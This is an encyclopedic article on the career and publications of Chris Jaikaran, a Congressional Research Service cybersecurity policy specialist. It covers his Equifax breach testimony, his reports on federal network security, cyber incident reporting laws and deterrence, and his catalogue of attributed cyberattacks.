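# Chris Jaikaran, cybersecurity policy specialist at the Congressional Research Service: career and main publications

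## The Congressional Research Service and Jaikaran's path to it

Chris Jaikaran is a Specialist in Cybersecurity Policy at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the agency within the Library of Congress that gives the US Congress nonpartisan research and analysis. *Cybersecurity* (2026), Jaikaran's survey of selected cyberattacks, dated 18 May 2026, lists that job title. Jaikaran's publications cover attacks by foreign states and criminals, the defence of federal networks, data breaches, and the laws that Congress has passed or might pass in response.

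### What CRS does for Congress

CRS began in 1914 as a small reference unit in the Library of Congress. For more than fifty years the unit, later called the Legislative Reference Service, mainly supplied facts and passed on research by other agencies, private organisations and scholars. A 1970 law gave it its current name and directed it to do more analysis of its own.

*The Congressional Research Service and the American Legislative Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) traces the need for such an agency to the separation of powers. Congress often has less information than the executive branch, which at that time employed more than 2.75 million people. If the executive could control what Congress knows, Congress would not be independent in practice. The same concern applies to cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal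 networks, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so a committee judging CISA's work has reason to consult somebody outside the department.

CRS works only for Congress. It serves the committees and Members of both chambers, regardless of party or seniority, and takes requests only from Members and their staff. In 2011 it had about 675 employees, including lawyers, economists, reference librarians and scientists.

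CRS analysts can help before a bill exists, when a Member of Congress wants to know whether a problem needs a law. Once the Member decides to act, an analyst can set out the options and the likely advantages and drawbacks of each. Analysts also suggest witnesses and questions for hearings, explain the effects of amendments, and help the House and Senate find where their versions of a bill differ. Each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, not CRS, drafts the bills. Analysts sometimes testify themselves, as Jaikaran did before a Senate committee in October 2017.

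### Options without recommendations

CRS makes no policy recommendations to Congress. Of its two sister agencies, the Congressional Budget Office supplies budget figures and cost estimates, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and recommends changes to them. A CRS author may report GAO's recommendations and explain what would probably happen if Congress agreed to them, but does not advise Congress to agree.

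Testimony by another CRS analyst illustrates this practice. In *Examining Local Needs in Disaster Recovery*, Jaroscak (2026) told a House subcommittee that CRS "takes no position on the desirability of any specific policy". The testimony concerned a federal grant programme for rebuilding after disasters, which Congress has never made permanent and funds afresh each time. Jaroscak reported that GAO and the housing department's inspector general both wanted Congress to give the programme a standing legal basis. The testimony explained the consequences but left the choice to the subcommittee. A permanent programme would give the housing department a larger role, which might require more staff. Block grants let local governments adapt their plans but can make spending harder to monitor, while approving money project by project gives tighter control and less freedom to adjust.

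Jaikaran followed the same rule in his 2017 testimony, *Consumer Data Security and the Credit Bureaus*. He offered the senators three options "to generate discussion" and added that they were not recommendations from CRS.

An option in one of Jaikaran's reports is a course that Congress could take, and its inclusion does not show that Jaikaran favours it. Authors decide which options to include and how much space to give the drawbacks of each, but those decisions are weak evidence of a personal leaning. In a statement of its core values, the Congressional Research Service describes a multi-layered review that checks its products for fairness, so colleagues also help shape the final text. Authors also take options from bills that Members have already introduced, as Jaroscak did.

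The rule allows CRS to help a Member who has already taken a side. The agency's 2011 account lists developing arguments for a Member's bill and anticipating criticism of it among the services an analyst can provide. An opponent of the bill can ask for help too. The service is nonpartisan because it is open to everyone in Congress on the same terms. Most of this work happens out of public view.

### Confidential work and published work

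According to its website, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) provides reports on major policy issues to Congress as a whole, and confidential memoranda, briefings and consultations to the individual offices that request them. CRS staff do not discuss work for one Member with another office or with anyone outside the agency. At a June 2026 hearing of the Committee on House Administration, CRS director Karen Donfried told lawmakers, "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS."

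The secrecy exists so that Members can test an unpopular idea or ask a basic question without reading about it in the press. Aftergood (2015), in *At CRS, Confidentiality is an End in Itself*, accepted this argument for keeping individual Members' requests and the answers to them confidential, but thought that a new CRS policy statement had pushed the principle "to the point of absurdity".

In one year, CRS produced more than 1,000 new reports and more than 2,500 updates, and handled about 62,000 requests for custom analysis and research. These figures come from a CRS annual report quoted in *Contrasting Views on Public Release of CRS Reports*, which the Federation of American Scientists published before official public release began. They work out to about seventeen requests for every new or updated report. The comparison is rough, since a request may take far less work than a report, and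 the figures cover the whole agency. Still, a list of Jaikaran's publications is not a full account of the job. It leaves out the memoranda and briefings, and doesn't show which Members asked for them or what they did with the answers.

### How the reports became public

Until 2018, there was no complete, official public collection of even the nonconfidential reports. Members of Congress had to release them one at a time, as the UNC Law Library explained in *CRS Reports Now Publicly Available from Library of Congress* (2018). In the R Street Institute's *Testimony to House Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee on CRS reports*, 25 former CRS employees noted that the agency also gave reports to journalists on request and that subscription services sold them. A web search found more than 27,000 CRS products, about 4,260 of them on government sites, but readers could not tell which were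 up to date. The former employees asked Congress to publish the reports and keep the memoranda and briefings confidential.

Congress required public access to Congressional Research Service (CRS) reports in section 154 of Public Law 115-141, enacted on 23 March 2018. The provision, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Equal access to Congressional Research Service Reports* (2021), requires the Librarian of Congress to run a free public website with CRS reports and an index, and to add each new or updated report as it comes out. The law excludes work that CRS prepared in response to a confidential request, as well as older reports that CRS no longer kept on its internal site for Congress when the law took effect. It only encourages publication of other nonconfidential products.

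The Library opened the site later in 2018. By March 2019 it offered more than 2,300 reports, and the Library had begun to add shorter products, according to an announcement in infoDOCKET's *More types of Congressional Research Service CRS reports added to official Congress.gov* (2019). The collection has since moved to Congress.gov, the main public site for federal legislation. In *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*, Ferguson (2025) described a search form that filters by author, topic, type, date and status, which makes it fairly easy to list one analyst's publications.

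Older copies are less reliable for finding reports by author. EveryCRSReport.com, an unofficial site that published the reports before the 2018 law required it, removed analysts' names from nearly all of them when it launched, as First Branch Forecast noted. The site's copy of the 2011 account of CRS still has "author name scrubbed" where the account had credited colleagues. The law also lets the CRS director remove employees' names from reports before release. Jaikaran's name is on the public copies of the main publications, but a search by name could miss something from the earliest years.

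### Reading a CRS byline

Each product has a code that shows its type. A report (R) is a full study that can run from a few pages to more than a hundred. An In Focus (IF) is a two-page brief that can serve as a meeting handout, and an Insight (IN) is a timely note of 1,000 words or less. Taylor's *Innovations in Support and Products*, a CRS manager's presentation, gives the limits for these two short forms. Testimony is coded TE. Jaikaran has written in both long and short forms. The In Focus *Legislating on Cybersecurity* (Jaikaran, 2024), for example, sets out what lawmakers may consider when they write cybersecurity laws, from training workers to securing supply chains.

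The front page of *Cybersecurity* (Jaikaran, 2018), a report of 9 March 2018 on issues before Congress, gives Jaikaran's job title as "Analyst in Cybersecurity Policy" and role on the report as "Coordinator". By May 2026 the job title was Specialist. Reports usually print the author's job title and the date on the front page, so others from between those dates can narrow down when the title changed.

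This method can mislead because CRS often revises a product and keeps the same code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs*, any change of content turns a report's status from "new" to "updated" and gives it a new version number, while "archived" marks a product that CRS has stopped updating. The job title on a revised report therefore dates from the revision, and the author may have held a different one when the report first came out. An author's earliest byline shows only that they had joined the agency by that date.

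### Education and earlier employment

No reliable public source gives Jaikaran's education or any job held before CRS. The Senate Banking Committee's official notice for its 2017 hearing, *Consumer Data Security and the Credit Bureaus*, lists only Jaikaran's job title and employer. Jaikaran's opening statement described the work at CRS but didn't mention a degree or an earlier job.

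## First years at CRS and the Equifax testimony, 2015 to 2018

### First documented role

The earliest known dated document that places Jaikaran at CRS is the 10 February 2016 edition of a directory of the agency's cybersecurity experts, which congressional offices could use to find a contact for each subject. It lists Jaikaran as Analyst in Cybersecurity Policy under four headings: critical infrastructure protection, cyberattack prevention and response, the Department of Homeland Security, and the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which makes the head of each federal agency responsible for managing risks to its information security. Jaikaran may have joined CRS in 2015 or earlier.

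Other CRS staff covered related subjects. Kristin Finklea, a specialist in domestic security, covered cybercrime, and John Rollins covered terrorism. The public copy of the directory omits many names, including those of its two authors. One was an Analyst in Cybersecurity Policy. Jaikaran is the only person in the table with that title, so he probably helped to compile the directory.

### A short introduction to cybersecurity

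By October 2017 Jaikaran had written *Cybersecurity: An Introduction* (IF10559), a brief paper for Congress in CRS's In Focus series. CRS later renamed it *Cybersecurity: A Primer* and kept revising it. Version 7 is dated 8 January 2025.

In that version, Jaikaran defines cybersecurity for policymaking as the security of cyberspace, which consists of devices, infrastructure, data and users. The 2017 testimony and the 2018 report also include users in cyberspace, so the idea dates from these early years.

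The federal government has no single definition of "cyber." Jaikaran quotes one from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to propose a national strategy. That definition covers computers, networks and the physical components that computers control, but not people. Jaikaran accepts it for a broad discussion of information technology but finds it too narrow for policymaking.

Jaikaran uses a smartphone as the example. An American company may design the phone, while a company abroad builds it with material from a third country. Its operating system borrows code from several firms. The owner connects it to networks at home and at work and installs applications that depend on still more companies. Jaikaran puts the user at the centre of the system because all of this exists to deliver something to a person.

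Under this definition, cybersecurity policy includes education, worker training, law enforcement and national defence. Some users are oblivious to their risks, so a law that dealt only with equipment would miss part of the problem. The 2025 version ends with seven kinds of action Congress could take, from studying an issue to regulating an industry. Jaikaran lists them alphabetically, which avoids ranking them.

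### The hearing of 17 October 2017

Equifax is a credit bureau, which collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders and others. In September 2017, news broke that attackers had got into its systems. Its former chief executive, Richard Smith, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 4 October, and the committee held a second hearing two weeks later.

In the Senate Banking Committee's *Crapo Statement at Data Security Hearing* (2017), the chairman, Mike Crapo, said members wanted to understand how credit bureaus protect data, how the government regulates them and whether Congress needed to fill any gaps. He also asked whether companies should encrypt all the sensitive consumer information they store. Equifax had encrypted some of its databases, but not the portal the attackers entered.

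Jaikaran was one of three witnesses. Andrew Smith, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, spoke for the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus. Marc Rotenberg was president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.

Downs (2017), in *Senate panel criticizes business practices of credit reporting agencies*, reported that senators from both parties criticised the industry. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called it a threat to national security. John Kennedy, a Republican, complained to the industry's lawyer that the bureaus took people's information without permission and sold it. Rotenberg wanted to prohibit the bureaus from sharing data unless consumers opted in. Downs did not mention Jaikaran, whose written statement mostly explained how breaches happen and how organisations respond.

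### Data security as risk management

Jaikaran told the committee that absolute security is unobtainable, so the usual goal is to manage risk. To do that, a company needs to know who might attack it, what weaknesses its systems have and how an incident would harm it. The harm can include lost business, a damaged reputation, penalties and payments to the people affected.

The statement described three attributes that computer scientists use to judge the security of data:

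- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised parties know the data. Encryption helps to preserve it, and a data breach violates it.
- **Integrity** means that authorised parties see the data as intended. Someone who secretly alters a record violates it.
- **Availability** means that authorised parties can reach the data when they choose. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, attacks availability, and backups help to preserve it.

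Jaikaran added a related idea, authentication, which is the ability to verify that data come from a trusted source. The internet's designers had assumed that users could trust one another, but that assumption failed as the network grew.

Not every software flaw creates a large risk. A "zero-day" is a flaw that somebody has discovered but not reported to the software's maker, so the maker has had no chance to fix it. Zero-days attract attention, but some are so hard to exploit that they pose little risk to a given company. Jaikaran said that most incidents involve known flaws that the victim has not patched. He cited a 2016 news article about a warning from a National Security Agency (NSA) official, so this was an informed judgement rather than a measured rate.

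### The Equifax breach in five stages

Jaikaran used Equifax as a case study and took the facts from Richard Smith's testimony. The five-stage framework came from earlier CRS analysis. He had already presented other cases in a recorded CRS event, *Cybersecurity: Anatomy of a Breach*. In 2017, Jaikaran could describe attacks in his statement as the work of humans, and therefore as happening at human speed, even though a computer runs a single command almost instantly.

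An attacker begins by examining the target. Business cards show how a company forms its email addresses, which often match user account names. Scanning tools show which programs a website runs. Jaikaran said a scan of the Equifax website where consumers dispute credit report errors could have revealed an outdated version of Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. He did not claim to know that the attackers had found it this way.

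The attacker then exploits a weakness to get in. The flaw in Apache Struts let an outsider run commands on the server remotely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had rated it critical, and the foundation that maintains the software had issued a patch. Developers had added the flaw to a common testing tool, so administrators could check whether their systems were still vulnerable. The Equifax breach therefore fit the usual pattern Jaikaran had described, in which attackers exploit a known flaw that already has a patch.

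Once inside, an attacker entrenches by exploring the network, reaching more systems, gaining wider permissions and collecting passwords or other credentials. Nobody had publicly explained how the attackers did this at Equifax. Jaikaran suggested that they may have used default administrator credentials, which many servers running Apache Struts still have. His source was a podcast interview with a former hacker who was speaking about such servers in general, so it is weak evidence about Equifax.

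Attackers benefit at this point from knowing things that defenders do not. Jaikaran quoted Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and previously the head of an NSA hacking unit, who had said that defenders know what they intend to have on their network, while attackers look for what is really there.

In the fourth stage the attacker steals data, alters it or blocks access to it. Finally the attacker exits, often after deleting the logs that would reveal the intrusion or creating an account for a later return. The public also did not know what the attackers did at Equifax in this last stage. The case study therefore gave a definite account of the flaw that let the attackers in, a less certain account of what they took, and little information about their movements in between and afterwards.

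Jaikaran concluded that defenders who place safeguards against each stage of an attack, an approach called defence in depth, have several chances to notice the attack and limit it.

### Exposure and exfiltration

Jaikaran distinguished between exposure and exfiltration in describing what happened to the Equifax data. Data are exposed when an unauthorised party can reach them on a company's network, and exfiltrated when that party takes them away. He compared this to a library, where a visitor can reach every book but borrows only one. It appeared that the data of over 145 million people had been exposed, and that some people had had credit card information or documents they had submitted in disputes taken.

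The difference had caused confusion since Equifax announced the breach. *The Equifax Data Breach*, written by the Congressional Research Service before the hearings, noted that Equifax had said information was "accessed". That could mean the attackers had only looked at it or had downloaded it.

Smith (2017) said in *Prepared Testimony of Richard F. Smith* that hackers had stolen sensitive information on over 140 million Americans. Jaikaran later relied on this testimony for the facts but claimed theft for only some of the people affected, without explaining the difference. The figure of 145 million is therefore best understood as the number of people whose data the attackers could reach, but it does not show that most of the data stayed on Equifax's network. Exposure is harmful even without theft, because unauthorised access breaks confidentiality.

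The number had risen during the inquiry. The Senate Banking Committee (2017) had given it as about 143 million consumers in the title of its first hearing.

### Incident response

Incident response means confirming an attack, learning what happened and limiting the damage. Jaikaran described it from the point of view of the organisation under attack and left out what the government might do in return. He wrote in general terms and did not judge how Equifax had handled its breach.

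An organisation can do much of the work before any attack by planning its response, training its staff and rehearsing. Jaikaran said the plan should involve more than the technical staff. Communications staff need to prepare messages for employees and the public, lawyers need to handle legal duties to report, and managers and the board are accountable for the company as a whole.

After an attack, investigators have to find out how the intruders got in and which data or systems they reached. The organisation may do this itself or bring in a business partner, a government response team or the police. Because several may be involved at once, Jaikaran advised deciding beforehand how they will coordinate and share information. The organisation can start limiting the damage while the investigation continues, and can use what it learns to improve its security and its plan.

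This takes time, so some delay between discovering an attack and telling the public is unavoidable. The statement gave no figure for a reasonable delay, which leaves the question open for any law on notification. A company that announces a breach too early may give people wrong information, but waiting leaves them unable to protect themselves.

### Three options for Congress

Jaikaran's statement ended with three options, none of them a recommendation, which differed in which companies they covered and how they would work.

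At the time, two federal agencies each had part of the power needed to examine credit bureaus for information security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued the safeguards rule for protecting personal financial information and could enforce it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could supervise credit bureaus before anything went wrong, but the law barred it from making or enforcing rules on information security. Jaikaran explained that Congress could let the CFPB check whether the bureaus followed the FTC's rule. A bureau could then correct weak security before the CFPB referred the case to the FTC. The CFPB might need a new programme and technically skilled staff to do this.

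Another option was to regulate how any organisation collects, uses and retains personal data. Jaikaran cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a Canadian law as examples. The United States had no overarching law of this kind. Such a law could limit what companies collect, require them to encrypt it, give consumers rights over it and set conditions for sharing it. It would apply to far more than credit bureaus. Jaikaran had warned that time allowed only a limited discussion, and his statement did not cover the costs to business or the difficulty of enforcement.

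Congress could also require credit bureaus, or any company that profits from consumer data, to disclose their data models. Jaikaran uses "data model" to mean a description of where a company gets its data, what new data it generates from them, and how it uses, stores and shares them. Companies could keep some parts secret, such as where they store the data. A person who learned that a shop or lender was passing information to a credit bureau might deal with that company less, or look for a way to opt out.

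Disclosure would work only indirectly. Credit bureaus collect people's data without asking them, as Kennedy complained at the hearing, so consumers would have to pressure the companies that supply the bureaus. Disclosure also would not by itself get a server patched. The examination option came closest to addressing what went wrong at Equifax, because an examiner could have asked how the company handled critical patches.

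### The 2018 report for the 115th Congress

Five months after the hearing, CRS published a much broader report, *Cybersecurity: Selected Issues for the 115th Congress*, which Jaikaran coordinated. It reviewed cyberattacks, the duties of federal agencies, recent laws and presidential orders, and ten policy issues, including critical infrastructure, data breaches, encryption, insurance, international issues and the security of internet-connected devices. According to the report, the 114th Congress (2015 to 2017) held 119 hearings on cybersecurity but passed only one new law on the subject, compared with five in the previous Congress.

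As coordinator, Jaikaran brought together sections by specialists in different fields. The title page names only him, but footnotes identify the author of each section. Rollins wrote on terrorists' use of cyberspace and Finklea on the Department of Justice, a division of work similar to that in the 2016 directory. Catherine Theohary covered the Department of Defense.

The sections Jaikaran signed include those on types of attack, the Department of Homeland Security, and data breaches. The section on breaches repeats some of the Senate testimony almost word for word and refers readers to it. The section on attacks also distinguishes exposed data, which an outsider had the opportunity to read, from disclosed data, which an outsider is confirmed to have read.

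The section on the Department of Homeland Security describes how the department defended other agencies' networks. It placed tools where those networks meet the internet to block known threats, and other tools inside the networks to find weaknesses. The department was also the lead federal agency for technical help to victims of cyberattacks. Eric Fischer, a senior specialist in science and technology, wrote the section on critical infrastructure, but its footnote lists Jaikaran first among three contacts for more information.

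## Reports on federal networks, incident reporting and deterrence, 2018 to 2022

### Short products, 2018 to 2021

Jaikaran's known publications from the three years after the March 2018 report are short. In 2020 he wrote an In Focus on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and he discussed the commission's proposals again in later reports.

Jaikaran was the sole author of *Cross-Cutting Issues in Cybersecurity Series* (IN11626, 3 March 2021), an Insight introducing a set of podcasts and Insights on subjects where cybersecurity meets another field of policy. It is an index with little analysis. For each topic, CRS analysts would record a discussion and publish an accompanying Insight listing the documents they had mentioned. At that date the series had one topic, financial institutions, which Jaikaran covered with Andrew Scott.

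Later that year Jaikaran and Paul Parfomak wrote an Insight on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline company. Such attacks helped start the debate in Congress about requiring companies to report them.

### The security of federal networks

Jaikaran's *Federal Cybersecurity* (R46926), dated 29 September 2021, covers the government's own computers. As in the Senate testimony, Jaikaran treats cybersecurity as a way of managing risk. It is a continuous process in which an agency must identify possible incidents, protect against them, and detect, respond to and recover from the ones that happen. The agency also needs to assess its risks before buying any tool, or it may spend a limited budget on the wrong things.

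Jaikaran used three attacks by foreign states as examples. In one, Russian attackers got into the update system of SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, and used it to send malware to customers. About 18,000 of the company's more than 300,000 customers were vulnerable, and by February 2021 officials knew of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers had entered. Replacing the software did not remove the attackers, because they had created extra credentials for other programs.

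In the Hafnium attack, which the US government attributed to China, hackers used four zero-day flaws in Microsoft's email server software to steal messages and other data. Chinese government hackers also stole personal information on 21.5 million people in 2015 from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency.

Jaikaran told the Senate in 2017 that most incidents involve known flaws that the victim has not patched. Prompt patching would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the software update itself carried the malware, or the first Hafnium intrusions, which happened before a patch existed. The breach at the personnel agency fits his description more closely, because the agency's inspector general had reported security weaknesses for years, although it is unclear how the hackers first got in.

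### Who is responsible, and under which laws

Three laws set the main rules for civilian agencies. The most important is FISMA, which Congress updated in 2014 to give the Department of Homeland Security a role in helping other agencies. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act, also from 2014, requires each agency's chief information officer to approve its technology purchases. The Privacy Act of 1974 governs how agencies collect, keep and disclose records about individuals. These laws mostly assign responsibilities and leave the choice of security measures to others.

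Jaikaran divides the work into three levels. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, sets strategy and oversees spending. CISA gives operational help, such as tools that scan agency networks, and can issue binding orders. One order gives agencies 30 days to deal with flaws the department finds in their internet-facing systems. Each agency runs its own security day to day, and its head remains responsible for the result. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes the standards, and each agency's inspector general checks its security every year.

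Enforcement is the weak point. Agencies can ask for waivers, and those that follow an order badly may face little consequence. OMB can put a new official in charge of a mismanaged programme, but CRS found no case in which it had done so. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, 23 of the inspector general's 26 recommendations for the 2020 financial year were left over from earlier years. Jaikaran noted that many of the common complaints that FISMA is ineffective are about how agencies carry out the law, which suggests that rewriting it might not fix the problem.

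### Five issues for Congress

One option was to clarify the law. Several officials shared responsibility for federal cybersecurity, and Congress had generally told them to coordinate without saying how. No statute established the posts of federal chief information officer and federal chief information security officer.

Another option was to set a minimum for cybersecurity spending, for example 0.75% or 1% of an agency's regular discretionary budget. Jaikaran calculated the share that 20 departments and agencies spent from 2017 to 2022. The Department of Homeland Security averaged 4.18%, the Department of Housing and Urban Development averaged 0.09%, and nine of the 20 averaged less than 1%. The share is a rough measure because it will be low for a department that mainly hands out grants, however well that department protects its systems. Jaikaran also cautioned that a minimum would not guarantee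 that agencies spent the money well.

Some of the 2022 figures look wrong. NASA's budget appears as $248.3 billion, about ten times the previous year's, which makes the share it spends on cybersecurity look tiny. The health department's cybersecurity spending rises twelvefold in a year. The averages for these two agencies are therefore unreliable.

Congress could also have agencies get more security services from CISA. This would help agencies that lack experts, but someone would have to decide whose budget would cover the services. A related option was to require newer tools. Traditional antivirus software looks for known malware, which attackers can easily alter. Endpoint detection and response instead learns each device's normal activity and reacts to anything unusual. Jaikaran thought it would probably have stopped the SolarWinds malware from contacting the attackers' servers. A "zero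 trust" design keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside the network. Artificial intelligence comes up only briefly, for instance as part of the computing that endpoint tools need.

The remaining issue was whether to make organisations outside the federal government report cyberattacks. Some already had to. Nuclear plants had one hour to report certain incidents to their regulator, for example, and hospitals had to report losses of patient data. Jaikaran set out six questions for a broader law:

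- Who must report?
- How serious must an incident be?
- What information must the report contain, and when is it due?
- Which agency receives it?
- How will the government process it?
- Will the government share it, and how?

The answers affect one another. Most existing rules apply only to certain organisations holding certain data, so a hospital that loses patient records must report the loss, but a police force that loses the same records need not. Victims may hesitate to report to a regulator or the police for fear of an investigation. Classifying the reports would protect them from spies but also keep them from companies that could use the warnings.

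### Four reporting bills

A month later Jaikaran compared four bills along similar lines in a short report (R46944), updated on 25 October 2021. Three covered cyber incidents in general and left a later rule to define which ones counted. The fourth, the Ransom Disclosure Act, covered only ransom payments.

| Bill | Who must report | What the report contains | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
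| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2021 (H.R. 5440) | At least critical infrastructure operators, cloud providers and managed service providers | The incident, affected systems, weaknesses and methods the attackers used | CISA | A later rule sets the deadline, which cannot be earlier than 72 hours after discovery | Subpoena, then a civil lawsuit |
| Cyber Incident Notification Act of 2021 (S. 2407) | At least federal agencies, federal contractors, critical infrastructure operators and cybersecurity companies | Similar, plus internet traffic information or malware samples | CISA | 24 hours after confirmation, with updates within 72 hours of new information | Up to 0.5% of the previous year's gross revenue for each day of noncompliance |
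| Cyber Incident Reporting Act of 2021 (S. 2875) | Critical infrastructure operators, and possibly others at high risk | Similar, plus details of any ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours after discovery, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Subpoena, then a civil lawsuit; federal contractors could lose government work |
| Ransom Disclosure Act (S. 2943) | Any organisation in interstate commerce or receiving federal funds, including local governments | Amounts, dates, currency and anything known about the attacker | Department of Homeland Security | 48 hours after payment | The department sets penalties by rule |

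The bills differed most in their reporting deadlines and penalties. Under S. 2407, a company with yearly revenue of $1 billion could have faced a fine of up to $5 million a day. H.R. 5440 and S. 2875 relied on subpoenas and the courts, and a company that ignored a subpoena would also have lost the legal protections that came with reporting. A short deadline gives the government earlier warning, but an early report is more likely to be incomplete or wrong.

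### The 2022 law and its unfinished rule

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) as part of a large spending law. In *CIRCIA*, Jaikaran (2024) identified S. 2875 and H.R. 5440 as the act's forerunners. Like S. 2875, the act sets reporting deadlines of 72 hours for a serious incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. CISA can ask a company for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the Department of Justice for a civil suit.

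The law's reporting requirements do not take effect until CISA issues a final rule defining who must report and what. CISA published a proposed rule for public comment in April 2024. It would cover critical infrastructure organisations above the government's size limits for small businesses, along with some smaller ones, such as makers of aircraft parts. CISA expected the rule to apply to more than 300,000 organisations, produce more than 200,000 reports and cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years.

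Jaikaran pointed out that this was a change of policy, because being part of critical infrastructure had not previously in itself placed any duty on a company. CISA had set a fairly low threshold for incidents so that it would receive enough reports to see patterns. In return, regulators could not use a report against the company that filed it, though they could act on the same facts if they learned them elsewhere.

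Many commenters on the proposed rule wanted it to be narrower, require less work and fit more closely with other agencies' reporting rules, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. After a lapse in the department's funding delayed meetings with affected organisations, CISA expected in July 2026 to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though others can do so voluntarily.

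### Deterring cyberattacks

In *Cybersecurity: Deterrence Policy* (R47011), dated 18 January 2022, Jaikaran asked how the United States might persuade adversaries not to attack. He used the Department of Defense's definitions of deterrence and denial. Deterrence influences an adversary's decisions through a credible threat, so that the adversary believes it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Denial stops the adversary from using something it wants to exploit, for example by patching a server so that an attack on it fails.

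Conventional deterrence depends on weapons that are expensive and held by only a few actors, who know what will happen if they use them, and on a history of countries following the rules. Jaikaran argued that these conditions are mostly reversed in cyberspace, where attacks are cheap, many states and criminals can carry them out, and nobody is sure what the response will be. Some experts conclude that deterrence cannot work there. The Solarium Commission agreed that Cold War models probably do not apply, but thought that better security and pressure on attackers' behaviour could still achieve some deterrence.

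Jaikaran classed 60 of the commission's 109 recommendations as strategies of denial, 7 as deterrence and 42 as both. By December 2021 the government had carried out 11 of the denial recommendations and 10 of those classed as both, but none of the 7 for deterrence alone. He suggested that denial is easier for Congress because it mostly involves domestic organisations, to which laws can apply directly.

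The count is weak evidence for this, because the government had carried out about a fifth of all the recommendations, and at that rate it would miss all seven by chance more than one time in five. Jaikaran's sorting is also debatable. He classed a new "declaratory policy", a public statement of how the country would respond to attacks, as denial, but elsewhere he describes stated responses as a tool of deterrence.

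The report covers three main means of deterrence:

- **Norms** are shared rules about which behaviour is acceptable. Two United Nations groups had agreed on 11 of them, including that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure or let others launch attacks from their territory. Jaikaran considered them too new to show whether states would comply.
- **Attribution** means working out who carried out an attack. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear a response. The government had become faster at this and had begun to name individuals, so Jaikaran judged that attribution was no longer the barrier it had been.
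- **Responses** can include diplomacy, sanctions, intelligence work and military force. US policy was that a response should be proportional but need not take place in cyberspace.

It is harder to decide whether to announce the responses in advance. The European Union had published a list of possible actions, but the United States had not. Supporters of secrecy say that it keeps the government flexible. It also protects cyber weapons, which often depend on a flaw that the target can fix once it knows about it. But a response cannot deter attackers who don't know about it. Jaikaran distinguished between describing a particular weapon, which could make it useless, and describing the general kinds of response available, which would not necessarily do so. A public list would deter attackers only if the government consistently acted on it.

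Congress could ask for such a list, direct agencies to take part in international work on norms, or create a cyberspace bureau in the State Department. Jaikaran reported GAO's finding that the department had not consulted other agencies during its first attempt to create one, and warned that acting alone again could lead to duplicated work.

### From Analyst to Specialist

The deterrence report and both 2021 reports list Jaikaran as Analyst in Cybersecurity Policy. By August 2023 his publications listed him as Specialist, as does the April 2024 brief on the reporting rule. His title changed between 18 January 2022 and August 2023, but no known source gives the exact date.

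## Cyberattack records, legislation and AI, 2023 to 2026

### A catalogue of attacks on American targets

Report R46974 is a running list of cyberattacks on American victims that the US government has publicly blamed on foreign states or criminals. Jaikaran wrote it because Congress was considering how to deter attackers and needed to know who they are, what they do and how the government identifies them. The ninth version, dated 18 May 2026, lists 47 state campaigns in one table and 45 criminal attacks in another. Each row gives the years, the country, the attacker, a short description and the official document supporting the entry.

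To find the attacks, CRS searched the websites of CISA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice. CRS includes an attack only if the government has named a culprit and published some supporting detail, such as a list of victims. News reports and research by cybersecurity companies don't count.

Jaikaran warns that the list is not comprehensive. The Justice Department's website has press releases only from 2009 onwards, and the search would miss any indictment the department unsealed without announcing it. Two think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Council on Foreign Relations, keep much longer lists, which use other standards of proof and include victims outside the United States. R46974 is therefore a good guide to which attackers the government has been willing to name with evidence,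 but not to how common cyberattacks are.

### How the government attributes an attack

Investigators start with the attacker's techniques, the malware and what it did. They then look for the infrastructure behind the attack, such as the servers that sent commands to the malware. They combine this evidence with analysis of why someone would choose that victim, and with outside research and reporting. They are supposed to test competing explanations as they work.

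The result comes with a level of confidence, which Jaikaran defines using a 2018 guide by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. High confidence means that investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party carried out the attack and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but alternatives remain possible. Low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. The tables don't list confidence levels, so a reader has to check the cited document to see how sure the government was.

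Jaikaran also ranks public claims by their authority. Statements by the US government are primary sources. A court's finding of guilt is the strongest of these, a grand jury indictment is slightly weaker, and an official's statement is the weakest. Research by a cybersecurity company is a secondary source. It usually includes evidence, but companies seldom have access to classified material such as intercepted communications, and they have generally avoided naming states. News reports that rely on unnamed officials rank lower still, because nobody else can examine the claim. Conjecture, such as a victim's own guess about who was responsible, ranks lowest.

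By this ranking, the older entries in the state table have stronger support than the recent ones. The entries for all 23 campaigns that ended in 2020 or earlier cite Justice Department announcements, almost all of them about criminal charges or guilty pleas. Only three of the 24 entries for campaigns that ended later do. The rest cite official advisories, joint statements, a sanctions notice and similar documents. Criminal cases take years to prepare, so some recent entries may gain stronger support in later editions. The ranking also doesn't account for the technical evidence in advisories, which can be extensive.

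### Separating states from criminals

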